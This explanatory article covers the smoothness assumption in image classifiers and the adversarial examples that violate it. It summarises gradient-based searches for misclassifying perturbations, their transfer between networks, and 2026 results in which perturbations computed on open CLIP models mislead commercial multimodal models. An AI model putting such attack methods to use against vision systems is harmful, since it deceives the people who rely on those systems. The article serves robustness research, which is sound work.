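# Smoothness priors in image classifiers and the claim that small perturbations preserve class labels

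## What is the smoothness assumption, and what does it say about images?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or one of a thousand kinds of object. A learning algorithm fits the classifier's rule to a training set of pictures that people have already sorted, and the rule then has to work on new pictures. It can only do so if new pictures relate to the training pictures in some regular way, so every learning method relies on an assumption about that relationship. The simplest assumption, called smoothness, is that nearly identical pictures should get nearly identical answers.

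The smoothness assumption combines two separate claims. The first is that a classifier's output should vary little around a training image. The second is that a small enough change to an image leaves what it shows unchanged. For example, a handwritten 7 with one slightly darker pixel is still a 7, regardless of how a classifier labels it.

### Pictures as points

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of brightness values. Listed in order, these values are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per value. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a point in 784 dimensions. Colour images have three values per pixel. The images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels and so have 3,072 dimensions. Colour photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, usually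 enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives them 150,528 dimensions. The values here run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

A perturbation, written r, is a change added to these values, so that the picture x becomes x + r. Calling r small requires a measure of size, called a norm, and two norms are common in this field. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. Adding 0.01 to all 784 values of an MNIST digit gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. Changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm 28 times as large. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the same uniform change of 0.01 has an ℓ2 norm of 3.88, although each pixel value changes no more than it did on the digit. Neither norm reliably measures how noticeable a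 change is to people. A finely striped picture looks the same when shifted sideways by one pixel, yet the change may be large in both norms.

The classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another. A picture's adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.

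### The smoothness prior before 2013

The assumption is much older than deep learning. The nearest-neighbour rule, a method from the 1960s, gives a new picture the class of the closest training picture, which makes sense only if closeness is evidence of a shared class. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, stated the assumption as a rule that if two data points are close, their outputs should be close as well. They added that without some such assumption, nobody could generalise from a finite training set to a possibly infinite number of test cases. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, used the name "smoothness prior" and described it as a preference for functions f such that f(x) ≈ f(y) whenever x ≈ y. It is a prior because the learner brings it to the data. Bengio, Courville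 and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, a survey of how networks learn features, put smoothness first in a list of general-purpose priors and called it the most basic.

These statements describe slightly different things. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux described the function that an algorithm picks. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien described the outputs that the data actually have, and the 2012 survey describes the target function that the algorithm is trying to learn. The usual argument connecting them is that if the target is smooth, a learner does well to prefer smooth functions. None of the three defines "close" numerically.

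Some of these authors restricted where the assumption applies. Chapelle and colleagues proposed a version only for high-density regions, where many real examples lie. Outputs can differ across a low-density region, which is where they wanted the decision boundary. In their example of telling a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1, a point exactly on the boundary would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. *Representation Learning* describes a related prior, in which natural images of a class lie on a manifold, a surface of much lower dimension than the whole space, and small variations along that surface tend to preserve the category. A perturbation in an arbitrary direction will generally leave such a surface, so these narrower versions never covered every small perturbation r.

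### A worked case: the kernel machine

Kernel machines were the main methods that relied on the smoothness prior, and their formula is simple enough to see it operate. The machine keeps training pictures x₁ to xₙ and scores a new picture by its resemblance to each:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The algorithm sets the weights αᵢ, and the width σ controls how close a picture must be to count as similar. Each training picture contributes a bell-shaped bump centred on itself. In a two-class problem, the sign of f determines the predicted class.

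How fast can f change? Take a single bump of weight 1. At distance d from its centre the slope has size (d/σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²). This is zero at the peak, rises as one moves down the flank, and dies away further out. Setting the derivative to zero puts the maximum at d = σ, where the slope is e^(−1/2)/σ, or about 0.607/σ. A move of length ‖r‖ therefore changes the bump by at most 0.607 · ‖r‖/σ. In the worst case every bump changes at its full rate and all the changes add up, which gives

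|f(x + r) − f(x)| ≤ ‖r‖ · Σ|αᵢ| · 0.607/σ

Suppose an MNIST classifier has σ = 5 and weights whose absolute values sum to 10. Its output f then changes by at most 1.21 per unit of ℓ2 distance. Adding 0.01 to every pixel is a perturbation of length 0.28, so it changes f by at most 0.34. If f(x) = 1, the predicted class cannot change until ‖r‖ reaches 0.82, equivalent to changing every pixel by almost 0.03.

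The bound is loose, since a bump whose centre is 3σ away has a slope of only 0.033/σ, about an eighteenth of the maximum. But the classifier's smoothness depends on both the width of the bumps and their weights, so the Gaussian formula alone doesn't make it usefully smooth. If fitting the training set takes weights that sum to 1,000, the guaranteed radius, by the same arithmetic, is a negligible 0.008.

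Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, later derived a finer bound of this type for Gaussian kernels. They also looked for small ℓ2 changes that would switch a classifier's prediction on individual MNIST digits. For kernel classifiers, the altered digit tended to look like its new class. For small neural networks trained with the usual methods, the prediction changed even though the digit plainly still looked like its original class. These few examples illustrate the difference more than they measure it, but they fit the idea that kernel methods benefit from the prior in a way that networks do not.

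### Why a local prior does not reach far

The drawback is that f(x) depends mostly on training pictures within a few widths of x. Bengio and colleagues proved that if the right answer changes sign at least 2k times along some straight line, a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least k bumps to match it, and so at least k training examples. They also proved that a machine with bumps centred on possible inputs needs at least 2^(d−1) of them to compute parity, which is whether a string of d bits contains an even number of ones. That is 524,288 bumps for 20 bits, and a number with 236 digits for 784 black-or-white pixels.

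Parity is a slightly odd example because flipping any single bit changes the right answer, so the smoothness assumption is false for it. The paper anticipates the objection that parity is a toy problem, and also notes that d + 1 bumps suffice if their centres can be anywhere. A more general concern comes from a classical rate for kernel regression, in which the error shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)) with n examples in d dimensions. If 10 examples achieve a given error in one dimension, achieving the same error in d dimensions takes on the order of 10^((4+d)/5) examples, which is about 400 for d = 9 and more than 10^157 for d = 784. To the extent that such methods work in practice, it may be because the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, in which case the rate depends on the dimension of the surface.

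In theory, a learner can use far fewer examples when the target function has many well-behaved derivatives. Cabannes and Vigogna (2023), in *How many samples are needed to leverage smoothness?*, derived lower bounds that show limits to this advantage. To estimate those derivatives, a learner needs enough samples close to one another, and these are scarce when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions.

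Ordinary photographs show a limit of the smoothness assumption. A photograph of a chair from the front is far in pixel space from one of the same chair from the side, so assuming that the label stays the same near the first doesn't help classify the second.

Deep networks seemed to avoid this problem. A deep network processes a picture in layers, each computing features from the previous layer's output. *Representation Learning* gives a counting argument for why this should help. A nearest-neighbour rule or a Gaussian kernel machine needs on the order of N parameters to distinguish N regions of the space, because each region needs its own. A network whose features can be on or off in any combination can distinguish up to 2^k regions with k active features, so ten features allow 1,024 combinations. The network can learn each feature from examples across the whole space, so it may give a sensible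 answer for a combination that no training picture contained. The survey also predicts that the more abstract features in higher layers will be invariant to most local changes of the input. It advises against relying on smoothness alone, but not against using it.

### Two claims in one passage

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues describe the argument that depth gives a network a "non-local generalization prior", with objects seen from different viewpoints as the example. They note that this argument assumes the network already generalises close to its training images. For a training image x and a small enough radius ε, the model should still assign a high probability to the correct class at any x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. They add that this kind of smoothness prior typically holds in computer vision, since "imperceptibly tiny perturbations of a given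 image do not normally change the underlying class".

The smoothness prior is the assumption that a model assigns nearly the same probability to x + r as to x. The label-preservation claim is that adding r doesn't change the picture's true class, meaning the class that people looking at it would assign. This claim is about pictures and people rather than the model, so it would be true or false even if nobody had ever built a classifier. The passage moves from the smoothness prior to the label-preservation claim within two sentences, and offers the claim as the reason for expecting smoothness. The claim is a good reason to want a smooth model, but it doesn't assure us that training will produce one.

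Either claim can fail while the other holds. If a small perturbation turns a correct answer into a wrong one without changing the true class, the result is an adversarial example. The 2013 paper became famous for finding such examples by search. If the perturbation changes the true class but not the classifier's answer, the result is called an invariance-based adversarial example, and the classifier is too smooth at that point. A classifier that gives every picture the same scores is as smooth as possible but cannot distinguish between classes.

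Szegedy and colleagues also state the label-preservation claim inconsistently. In their introduction they expect robustness because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", but in the later passage they write only that small perturbations "do not normally" change the category.

The claim that small perturbations cannot change an image's class is too strong. A long series of pictures can turn a handwritten 0 into a handwritten 1, with each step too small to see. People call the first picture a 0 and the last a 1, so their label must change somewhere along the way. If steps below a certain size never changed any picture's class, every picture would belong to the same class. This argument doesn't refute the weaker claim that small perturbations do not normally change the class, because that claim only concerns pictures that occur in practice, and few of those are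 ambiguous. The distance between classes in real datasets is an empirical question, which researchers study under the name r-separation.

### Continuity is cheap, steepness is the question

Common networks compute class scores that are continuous functions of the input, which means one can keep the change in the scores below any chosen tolerance by making the change in the input small enough. A typical layer multiplies its input by weights, adds constants and applies a function such as max(0, z), and none of these steps has a jump in it. In their abstract, Szegedy and colleagues describe the mappings that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous", which is wrong if taken literally. Only the final class label jumps at the decision boundary, as it must if different pictures are to receive different labels.

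Chapelle and colleagues concede in a footnote that their smoothness assumption, strictly speaking, refers only to continuity. Continuity alone is almost useless here because it guarantees only that the scores barely change within some radius, which could be as small as a billionth of a grey level. A continuous function can also fit any finite set of labelled pictures and behave however one likes between them.

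The important property is therefore the function's steepness, which the Lipschitz constant measures. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number C for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C · ‖x − y‖ holds for every pair of inputs, which makes it the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For a differentiable function, it equals the steepest slope anywhere. The figure of 1.21 in the kernel example is an upper bound on such a constant. A local Lipschitz constant is defined the same way, but only over a neighbourhood of one image.

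Hein and Andriushchenko used the local constant to derive a guarantee. Suppose class c has the highest score on x, with a lead of f_c(x) − f_j(x) over class j. To change the answer to j, a perturbation has to eliminate that lead, which can shrink no faster than the steepest nearby slope of f_c − f_j. With a lead of 2 and a local constant of 4, no perturbation shorter than 2/4 = 0.5 can change the answer to j, provided the neighbourhood extends at least that far. The smallest such quotient over all rival classes is a lower bound on the adversarial distance. For a linear classifier, it is the exact distance, ignoring the limits on pixel values. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) builds on the same quotient.

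A Lipschitz constant therefore means little without the lead, the gap between the top score and the next highest. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten raises both its constant and every lead tenfold, but each picture stays exactly as far from the boundary as before.

A large global constant also isn't evidence against the smoothness prior. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. Those transitions would make its global constant huge, even though ordinary pictures never come near them. On networks with a single hidden layer, their guarantees from local constants were always larger than those from global constants, by a factor of about one and a half for MNIST with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) and nearly eight for CIFAR-10 with dropout (which switches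 off random units during training).

Computing these constants exactly for a real network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Szegedy and colleagues instead bounded the constant of a stack of layers by the product of the layers' own constants. For AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet network, they give upper bounds for eight layers that range from 2.75 to 11. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, not counting the normalisation layers. They point out that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples but large ones do not show that any exist, so a bound of 790,000 does not settle whether AlexNet has them.

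For deeper networks the shortcut becomes absurd. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound for ResNet50, a 50-layer network, with the steepest slope they measured at 200,000 ImageNet pictures. The two differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. Vision transformers, a newer design, have no finite upper bound of this kind, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input with one another. (The function x² has the same property: it is continuous, and it gets steeper without limit.)

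Khromov and Singh think the measured slopes are much closer to the true maximum than the product bound is. In a two-dimensional toy problem, small enough for them to sample a million points, the steepest slope they found was 144. The steepest at the training points was 136, and the product bound was 389. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the steepest slopes and blended them into new inputs, where the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. This is decent evidence, though sampling can still miss a narrow steep spot in 150,528 dimensions.

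They also found that slopes grow during training, by a factor of 63 for one small network on a simplified version of MNIST. Some of that growth may only reflect larger scores, which would also increase the top class's lead over the others. To learn how far a particular picture is from a deep network's decision boundary, one has to search for the boundary.

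## What did the first searches for nearby misclassified images find?

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search as a minimisation problem. Given an image x that the classifier f gets right and a wrong class l, they sought the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly for every wrong class would give the adversarial distance of x, which is the smallest of the resulting norms.

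For a deep network the exact solution is generally out of reach. Part of the trouble is that f(x + r) = l is either true or false, so an optimiser can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. They therefore replaced the condition with the network's loss for class l, a number that falls gradually as the network's probability for l rises, and minimised

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

with the pixel values still confined to the range from 0 to 1. The first term favours short perturbations, the second favours the wrong class, and the weight c sets the exchange rate between them. For a given c they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard method that follows the slope downhill, estimates the curvature from its recent steps and respects the limits on pixel values. They then repeated this for different values of c, which is called a line search.

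A two-class example shows what c does. Suppose the correct class leads by 2, and moving straight towards the boundary reduces the lead by 4 per unit of distance, so that the boundary is 0.5 away. Let the loss be log(1 + e^lead), the usual choice. With c = 3 the minimum lies at distance 0.23, which is too short to change the answer. With c = 1 it lies at 0.77, which changes the answer but goes further than necessary. As c approaches 2 from below, the distance shrinks towards 0.5. (The paper asks for the smallest c that works. With the formula as printed, the shortest perturbation comes from the largest one, so this is presumably a slip.)

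The method would find the shortest perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search can return a longer one. Each distance it produces is therefore an upper bound on the adversarial distance. Finding a misclassified image proves that an error exists that close to the original, but a failed search wouldn't rule one out.

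### Handwritten digits

For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified image very close to the original. Their MNIST classifiers were small: three linear ones with different amounts of weight decay, two networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, and one built on an autoencoder, a network that first learns to reconstruct its own input.

They reported distortion as the root of the mean squared change per pixel. Multiplying by √784 = 28 turns this into an ℓ2 length. The same conversion works for Gaussian noise, since noise with standard deviation σ changes a typical pixel by about σ.

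| Classifier | Test error | Average ℓ2 length that gave 0% accuracy | Error under noise of length 2.8 (σ = 0.1) | Error under noise of length 8.4 (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 1.7 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium | 9.4% | 2.8 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, very strong | 20% | 3.9 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Sigmoid, 100 + 100 units | 1.64% | 1.6 | 0% | 5% |
| Sigmoid, 200 + 200 units | 1.54% | 1.8 | 0% | 4.3% |
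| Autoencoder, 400 units | 1.9% | 2.4 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

For the smaller sigmoid network, perturbations with an average length of 1.6 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of length 2.8 caused no errors on those images, and noise of length 8.4, about five times the adversarial length, caused errors on 5% of them. Noise with σ = 1, a length of 28, made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy on them was still 51%. Much of this gap comes from the number of dimensions.

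The rows for the linear classifiers may be the most informative. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, yet the first linear classifier had its boundary about as close to the digits as the two sigmoid networks did, so a boundary that close doesn't require depth. Very strong weight decay pushed the boundary out to 3.9, but the resulting classifier got a fifth of the test digits wrong.

### Photographs

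On AlexNet the perturbations were far less visible. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 per value, or 1.7 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image file. At 224 by 224 pixels, this is an ℓ2 length of about 2.5, in the same range as the MNIST figures, but the distortion is spread over 192 times as many values. Szegedy and colleagues picked the published examples at random, and these include photographs of various objects that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" after the change. They also tested a network with about a billion parameters that had learned its features from unlabelled YouTube images. A car detector built on those features stopped recognising cars after similarly slight changes.

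The only evidence presented that the altered images kept their true class is the printed pictures. This seems good enough for the photographs, since the changes are hard to see without tenfold magnification.

### The same images fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the exact position of these errors was an accident of a particular training run. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second. They then searched for adversarial examples against each network and tested them on the other two.

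With perturbations of minimal length, the examples mostly caused errors only in the network they were made for. Examples made for the 100 + 100 network caused 26.2% errors in the larger network trained on the same half of the data, and 5.9% in the network trained on the other half, where random noise of the same size caused 2.4%. Lengthening the perturbations from about 1.7 to 2.8 without changing their direction raised the error rates to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that length still caused less than 3%.

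The low figures at minimal length are not very surprising, because a minimal perturbation stops just past its own network's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further on. The 43% figure is harder to dismiss. The two networks had no training images in common, so overfitting to particular examples can't fully explain it. The cause must lie at least partly in something the networks share, such as the data distribution or the training method.

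They also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, for the hidden layers as well as the input. This reduced one small network's ordinary test error to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% under weight decay alone. They were testing generalisation and gave no figure for whether the retrained network was more resistant to adversarial examples.

### What the layer bounds can tell us

Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a perturbation. A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b). Adding b doesn't change the distance between two points, and max(0, z) never moves two numbers further apart, so the layer stretches distances by at most W's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters across the whole picture, which allows the Fourier transform to break its enormous matrix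 into one small matrix per spatial frequency. The bound is the largest stretch among these small matrices. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each patch, don't increase distances.

The five convolutional layers have bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. The running product is 27.5 after two layers, about 15,900 after five, and about 790,000 after all eight, which is the figure mentioned earlier.

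Real perturbations may all grow by far less than this factor. To grow by the full factor, a perturbation would have to point in the direction that the first layer stretches most, come out pointing in the direction that the second stretches most, and so on through the network, with no unit setting any part of it to zero. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

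The larger the product, the shorter the adversarial perturbations it can rule out. If the whole network has constant L, a perturbation r changes the difference between two class scores by at most √2 · L · ‖r‖. Suppose the correct class leads by 10. With L = 790,000, this limit rules out only adversarial perturbations shorter than about 0.000009, whereas the ones found against AlexNet had a length of about 2.5. With L = 1 and the same lead, it would rule out all those shorter than about 7, including the ones found against AlexNet. However, a network with L = 1 might not achieve a lead of 10 on real photographs, because the limit on steepness also limits how far apart the scores can get.

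The bounds also don't explain, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged, why the same perturbation works on separately trained networks.

### Pockets, or something like the rational numbers

A network that gets 98% of new digits right must be wrong on only a small share of the images that occur in practice, yet the experiments found an error next to every image tested. Szegedy and colleagues suggested two descriptions of the error set, the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong. In the first, adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. In the second, they are extremely improbable but "dense", much like the rational numbers. The rationals take up no length on the number line, so a randomly chosen point is almost never rational, but every interval contains some.

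The second picture can't be literally true for a network with continuous scores. If the correct class has the highest score at x, it also has the highest score everywhere within some small radius of x, so that neighbourhood contains no errors. Likewise, an image that the network misclassifies by some margin is surrounded by a neighbourhood of other misclassified images, so the error set has positive volume, unlike the rationals.

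Read loosely, both pictures imply that an error lies close to almost every image and that random perturbations of similar length almost never reach one. The MNIST figures fit this at a length of 2.8. At 8.4, however, one random perturbation in twenty produced an error in the smaller sigmoid network, which is rather often for errors that are supposed to be vanishingly rare. The errors might be small scattered pockets or a few large regions whose edges pass close to the images, and a search for the nearest error would return a short distance in either case. Szegedy and colleagues presented their account as a possible explanation and added that they did not have a deep understanding of how often such errors occur.

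### The same discovery from computer security

A second group independently developed a similar search while working on spam and malware. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace this work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email could get it past a linear spam filter and still leave it readable. By 2013 some researchers believed that nonlinear classifiers were safer. Šrndić and Laskov had attacked a malicious PDF detector that used a Gaussian kernel, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suggested that the kernel's complicated transformation was protecting the detector.

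That attack suited linear classifiers, and the obvious next step was to design one for kernel classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017) did so by following the slope of the classifier's score. The score of a Gaussian kernel machine is easy to differentiate, so its slope can be computed at every point. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, while Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident error within a fixed limit on the size of the change. They reasoned that a defender could catch an input that barely crossed the boundary by moving the decision threshold slightly.

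The 2013 paper's one experiment with images used a linear support vector machine, trained on 100 digits to distinguish 3s from 7s. (A support vector machine is a kernel machine whose training sets most of the weights αᵢ to zero.) The search changed a 3 by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, or 6.4 per pixel on average, and produced an image that the machine classified as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. Biggio and Roli later described these digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, but the 2013 paper gives a linear kernel for that experiment.

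The nonlinear results come from PDF files, which the classifiers represented by counting keywords. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade the linear machine. Gaussian kernel machines were harder to evade, but the search succeeded against them too. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than either, but this was because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, which left the search with no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, it began to succeed against the networks as well, which illustrates why a failed search is weak evidence of robustness.

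Szegedy and colleagues summarised their main result by writing that the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods does not hold for deep networks. The PDF experiments show that kernel methods aren't safe either, because the radius that a Gaussian kernel guarantees can be negligible.

However, adding ten keywords is not comparable to changing a picture imperceptibly. For images, the best comparison is the handful of digits that Hein and Andriushchenko examined, where kernel machines gave more sensible results than small networks. Together, these results support only the conclusion that kernel machines can be evaded but may still have larger adversarial distances than networks on images.

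### Models without robust training in 2026

Biggio and Roli argued that minimal perturbations are the wrong measure of security, and that researchers should instead report how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. Most researchers now do something close to this. They set a limit on the change, usually in the ℓ∞ norm, and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest available search for misclassified images within that limit. A limit of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to eight grey levels.

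By this measure, ordinary image classifiers have not improved. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested a standard network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 0% against perturbations that change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10 images, such perturbations have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.7, about what Szegedy and colleagues had needed on MNIST.

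Training on far more varied data has not fixed the problem either. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pairs of images and captions on the web, and it classifies a picture by choosing the best-fitting of several descriptions. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version on 16 datasets. Average accuracy was 69.8% on unaltered images, 1.6% at a budget of 1/255 (one grey level, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record) and 0.0% at 2/255. In a separate test, the model had to find a photograph's caption, and its first choice was right 86.0% of the time without perturbations and 0.4% of the time at 2/255.

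These figures still depend heavily on the search method. CLIP's average accuracy at 2/255 was 26.9% under a search that tries out changes without using gradients. Relying on that search alone would overstate the model's robustness.

Size alone doesn't seem to help a model resist attacks. *Dithering Defense* (2026) covers attacks on DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels, in versions with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. Each version had to retrieve photographs of the same Oxford landmark. The largest has a precision score of about 89% on unaltered images, but all three scored below 1.6% under every attack.

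Multimodal models, which pass an image through an encoder such as CLIP and then to a language model, inherit the weakness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA, an open model of this kind. Perturbations of up to 4/255 reduced its average caption score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, from 100.3 to 9.6, and its accuracy in answering questions about images from 54.6% to 14.0%. A stronger search at 8/255 reduced that accuracy to zero.

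These tests gave the searcher full access to the model. Commercial models are harder to search because outsiders cannot compute their slopes, but the transfer between networks found in 2013 reduces this difficulty. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations using only open CLIP models, then showed the images to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. At 16/255, the models described a different scene, chosen in advance, in 77.1% of cases. At 8/255, the average over six of them was 47.7%. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. For GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high reasoning setting.

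These percentages are not directly comparable with robust accuracy, because a language model judged whether each description matched the chosen scene, and the perturbation budget of 16/255 was sixteen times the one that reduced CLIP's score to nearly zero. It is also unclear how the companies trained these models. They may have trained some of them against perturbations, which makes a classifier harder to fool.

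Ordinary image damage has a much milder effect on multimodal models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports results for open models from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families on images that were blurred, warped, resized or similarly damaged. At the highest severity, the most harmful type of damage lowered the accuracy of each of seven models by between 7 and 14 percentage points, even though such damage can change the pixels far more than any of the searched perturbations.

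## Why can a classifier withstand large random noise and fail under a much smaller chosen change?

The MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues mostly withstood random noise several times as large as the chosen perturbations that fooled them. Much of this gap would appear even in a classifier with a single flat boundary, so it is not specific to neural networks. In such a classifier, the number of pixel values determines the size of the gap.

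### A flat boundary

Take a two-class linear classifier with the score

f(x) = w · x + b

Here w holds one weight per pixel value, and w · x is the sum of every value multiplied by its weight. The sign of f decides the class, so the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Suppose that f(x) is positive. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by

w · r = ‖w‖ ‖r‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between r and w. The score falls fastest when r points directly against w, by ‖w‖ per unit of length, so the shortest perturbation that brings it to zero has length f(x)/‖w‖. This is the adversarial distance, a.

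If r has a random direction, only the cosine changes. We can choose d perpendicular axes, with one along w. By Pythagoras, the squared cosines between r and these axes add up to 1. Since r is equally likely to point in any direction, each squared cosine averages 1/d, and the cosine with w is typically about 1/√d in size. The typical shift in the score is therefore about ‖w‖‖r‖/√d.

For CIFAR-10, √3072 is about 55, so a random perturbation has to be about 55 times as long as the best chosen one to move the score equally far. The factor is 28 for MNIST and 388 for ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. Half of the random perturbations also move the score away from the boundary.

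Adding up the effect of each pixel gives the same result. The shift w · r is a sum of d products, one per pixel value. A chosen perturbation gives every product the same sign, so they all add up, while a random perturbation gives them mixed signs, so most of the sum cancels. The random perturbation is nearly parallel to the boundary, and movement parallel to the boundary doesn't change the classifier's answer.

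### The chance that Gaussian noise changes the answer

Suppose the noise adds an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The shift w · r is then Gaussian too, with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The answer changes if the shift lowers the score by more than f(x), which equals a‖w‖. The factor ‖w‖ cancels, and the probability of an error is

Φ(−a/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z. The dimension has dropped out as well. It matters only for the length of the noise, which is about σ√d.

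Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, provide a realistic value for a. They searched around test images for the boundary of a ResNet-50 that had learned CIFAR-10 in the usual way. Perturbations of length 0.1 changed the answer for a little under half of the images, and perturbations of length 0.25 for nearly all of them. For an image with a = 0.1 and a flat boundary, the formula gives:

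| σ per pixel value | In grey levels | ℓ2 length of the noise | Length relative to a | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0018 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 10^669 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 1.1 | 11 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.05 | 13 | 2.8 | 28 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 5.5 | 55 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 11.1 | 111 | 31% |

Random noise of the same length as the chosen perturbation essentially never changes the predicted label. Noise 55 times as long changes it about one time in six. The chance of an error can't exceed 50% however strong the noise is, because a flat boundary leaves half of the space on the correct side.

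The formula applies to one image at a time and can be very inaccurate when used with an average distance. The smaller sigmoid network had an average distance of 1.6. For that distance, the formula predicts about one error in 20 million at σ = 0.3, but Szegedy and colleagues measured an error rate of 5%. Most errors come from the images closest to the boundary, and the average doesn't show how close those images are. Their search also found only upper bounds on the distances, and a real boundary may curve towards an image, in which case noise causes more errors than the formula predicts.

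The probability that the answer survives is a simple case of probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier's answer stays the same under a random perturbation of a stated kind and size. Here it equals 1 − Φ(−a/σ). Allowing a small share of failures can greatly reduce the accuracy lost in making a model robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a result of this kind for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Requiring good predictions under all but a fixed share of perturbations lowers accuracy, but the drop shrinks like 1/√d as the dimension d grows. If the requirement covers every perturbation, the drop does not vanish as d grows.

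### Limits on each pixel

Many tests limit the ℓ∞ norm instead, so that each pixel value may change by up to ε. An attacker reduces the score most by changing every pixel by ε, lowering values with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. The score then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically shifts by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w.

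The gap is now the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which depends on the classifier. For CIFAR-10, it is √d, or 55, with equal weights and about 0.8√d, or 44, with weights that resemble Gaussian draws. With the Gaussian-like weights, changing each value of the image with a = 0.1 by 0.0023, about 0.6 of a grey level, is enough to change the classifier's decision if the signs are aligned. With random signs, a change of 26 grey levels per value would succeed about one time in six.

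Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, calculated the ratio of random to chosen perturbation size for a family of norms, and for Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. They note an exception for classifiers that use only one pixel, where random and chosen ℓ∞ perturbations are about equally effective because there are no contributions from other pixels to cancel. The ℓ2 gap for such a classifier is still √d, because almost all of the length of random ℓ2 noise lies in pixels that the classifier ignores. Their Gaussian result also implies that the gap shrinks if the noise is concentrated in directions that the classifier relies on.

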